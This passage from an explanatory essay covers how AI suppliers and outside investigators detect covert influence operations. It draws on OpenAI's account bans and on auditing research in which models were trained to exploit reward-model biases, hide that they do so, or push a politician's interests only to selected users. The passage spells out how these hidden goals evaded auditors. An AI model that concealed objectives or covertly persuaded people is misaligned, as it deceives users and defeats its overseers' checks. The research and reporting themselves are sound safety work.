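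In the Iranian case, the model did more of the writing. The operators used it to refine long articles about the war between the United States and Iran, and to write to editors under the names of seven invented journalists. OpenAI found almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly two million Facebook followers. The earliest dated from July 2025, about 15 months before OpenAI announced the bans. The operators also produced batches of social media comments, which attracted little attention. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports ratings of Category 4 for the articles and Category 2 for the comments. OpenAI had access to the prompts and could see what the articles were meant to achieve, but it didn't know who had ordered them. It thought that a commercial firm was probably working for a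 client, but it couldn't identify the firm.

Suppliers learn more when they share what they find. In 2025 Anthropic exposed an influence operation that had used its models. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), details in Anthropic's report linked the operation to the actor behind "A2Z", an operation OpenAI had disrupted the year before. Evidently, a ban by one company had not stopped that actor. Another Russian influence network, Politology, paid for both ChatGPT and Claude, according to invoices described in Lautman's *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* (2026). If operators divide their work between suppliers, each supplier may see only harmless-looking pieces.

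An instruction that looks damning can also have an innocent explanation. Velez and colleagues told a chatbot to argue quietly against universal basic income because they were studying covert persuasion. A novelist might ask for propaganda from an imaginary regime, and campaign staff might ask for fifty ways to oppose a data centre and then publish them under the campaign's name. The supplier has to find out how the text was used before it can say that anyone hid anything.

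### Private models and private conversations

None of this works when operators run a downloaded model on their own machines, as those in Frenkel and colleagues' investigation could. If Dark Clark's staff had used such a model to write their reports, OpenAI would have had nothing to read. The cases that suppliers publish therefore come from operators who chose a commercial service and were careless enough to describe their work to it.

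Some operators who avoid commercial models for propaganda may still use them for translation, code or office work. Dark Clark suggests that such use can be enough to expose an operation. But this advantage may not last, because other operators can learn from OpenAI's reports which prompts to avoid.

Monitoring also intrudes on the privacy of innocent users. Suppose a supplier has 100 million users, of whom 1,000 run covert operations, and its software catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of other users. It would flag 900 operators and about 100,000 innocent people. To tell them apart, staff would have to read private conversations, which may include medical worries, legal problems and drafts the writer decided not to send.

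Relying on some signals would also hurt people whom the operators' own governments repress. The Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines operators connected through virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location. OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia, so an ordinary Russian who wants to use ChatGPT has to use one too. OpenAI shared information on both cases with the authorities. Sharing is easy to defend for a documented state campaign, but a company that routinely shared information would sometimes pass on the private messages of a dissident or a journalist. A supplier can limit this harm by having staff read only the conversations that prompted a flag and by requiring stronger evidence before it passes anything on, but it would then miss operators who reveal themselves only in unrelated paperwork.

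### Auditing a model for a hidden objective

Without incriminating prompts, an investigator can still examine the model itself. Researchers have tested how well this works by building models with secret goals and asking others to find those goals.

In 2025 Anthropic's researchers trained a version of Claude to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that rate a model's answers during training. They invented 52 biases that such programs might have, such as rating recipes higher when they contain chocolate. The model learned to exploit these biases and to hide this. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* describes how four teams then tried to find out what was wrong with the model. Three teams had its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and samples of its training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth team, which could only send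 the model messages and read its replies, failed.

The fourth team may have been unlucky or less skilled, so its failure doesn't prove that the task was impossible from outside. The exercise also doesn't show which kind of access mattered most, though *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes the successes largely to the training data. Some of the teams' techniques were quite simple. For example, the model had learned not to reveal its secret when it spoke as the assistant, but it sometimes did so when the auditors made it write the user's next message.

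Later researchers replaced the human teams with AI auditors, which can repeat the exercise without remembering the answer.

| Test | What the auditors could use | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025: three human teams | Weights and training data | 3 of 3 |
| Anthropic, 2025: one human team | Messages and replies only | 0 of 1 |
| Anthropic, later in 2025: AI auditor, same model | Chat, training data and tools for reading the model's internals | 13% of single runs; 42% when many runs pooled their findings |
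| Sheshadri and colleagues: AI auditor, 56 models | Chat | 35.5% |
| Sheshadri and colleagues: the same auditor | Chat and the best additional tool | 58.0% |
| Lamerton and Roger: fixed prompts | Outputs, without knowing whom the model favoured | 0% |
| Lamerton and Roger: fixed prompts | Outputs, knowing whom it favoured | 0–17%, depending on the technique and model |

The 13% and 42% come from Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, which warns that the team also used this test while developing the auditor. The percentages in the table aren't directly comparable. For instance, Sheshadri and colleagues allowed the auditor ten guesses and counted it as successful if any of them was right. All 56 models had a hidden behaviour, so the results don't show how often the auditor would have reported one in a model that had none.

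Two of those behaviours come close to covert persuasion: a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and scepticism about AI regulation that appeared only when users discussed specific laws. On one version of the model sceptical of regulation, the auditor identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone, and in 15 of 16 when a second model wrote a wide range of openings for the suspect model to continue. The best results overall also came from tools of this kind, which need no access to the model's internals.

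The auditor's success depended heavily on how the researchers had hidden the behaviour. When they trained models on example conversations and then penalised them for admitting the behaviour, the auditor's average success across all the tools was 22%. No tool improved on plain chat by more than about two percentage points. An operator who hid a persuasive goal with similar care could expect it to be similarly hard to detect.

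Lamerton and Roger's result is the most discouraging for an outsider. Their models encouraged extreme acts that would benefit one politician, but only in conversations with users who already held suitably extreme views. Using fixed prompts and not knowing who the politician was, the auditors found nothing in 1,800 outputs from the four main models, although for a third of those outputs they knew what kind of user would trigger the behaviour. However, a persuasion agent meant to change many minds can't be so selective. If it pushed its message in 3.4% of conversations, a tester who held 87 ordinary conversations would have a 95% chance of encountering the push at least once, but might not recognise it.

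### An agent seen only from outside

An investigator who finds a suspicious account on a forum has less access than even Anthropic's unsuccessful team. That team knew it was dealing with a language model that had something to hide, and it could start new conversations at will. The auditing tools that did best can make a model continue raw text or write the user's side of a conversation, which an investigator can't do by replying to an account on Reddit.

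The audits looked for goals that researchers had trained into a model, but a covert agent's goal may instead be written in its instructions, which would be easier for most operators. A model might reveal written instructions more readily than a trained habit, but the audits did not test this. Operators can also rewrite instructions overnight, so conversations from different weeks may reflect different goals.

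For outsiders, checking a suspicion is much easier than forming one. Lamerton and Roger's prompts worked only when the auditors knew which politician to ask about, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that their auditor often had the relevant evidence but didn't guess what it meant. The matched test for the mayor's race needs only 224 conversations because the journalist already suspects who benefits. That suspicion would usually have to come from other evidence, such as a payment, a shared device or a tip from a model supplier.

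Even then, the test is awkward to run on a forum. Each of the 224 conversations would need a different believable persona, since an agent with a memory would notice one person asking the same thing repeatedly. If the agent answered only half of them, the investigators would need 448. They would be running hundreds of invented personas in a community that hadn't agreed to it, which is what r/changemyview's moderators objected to.
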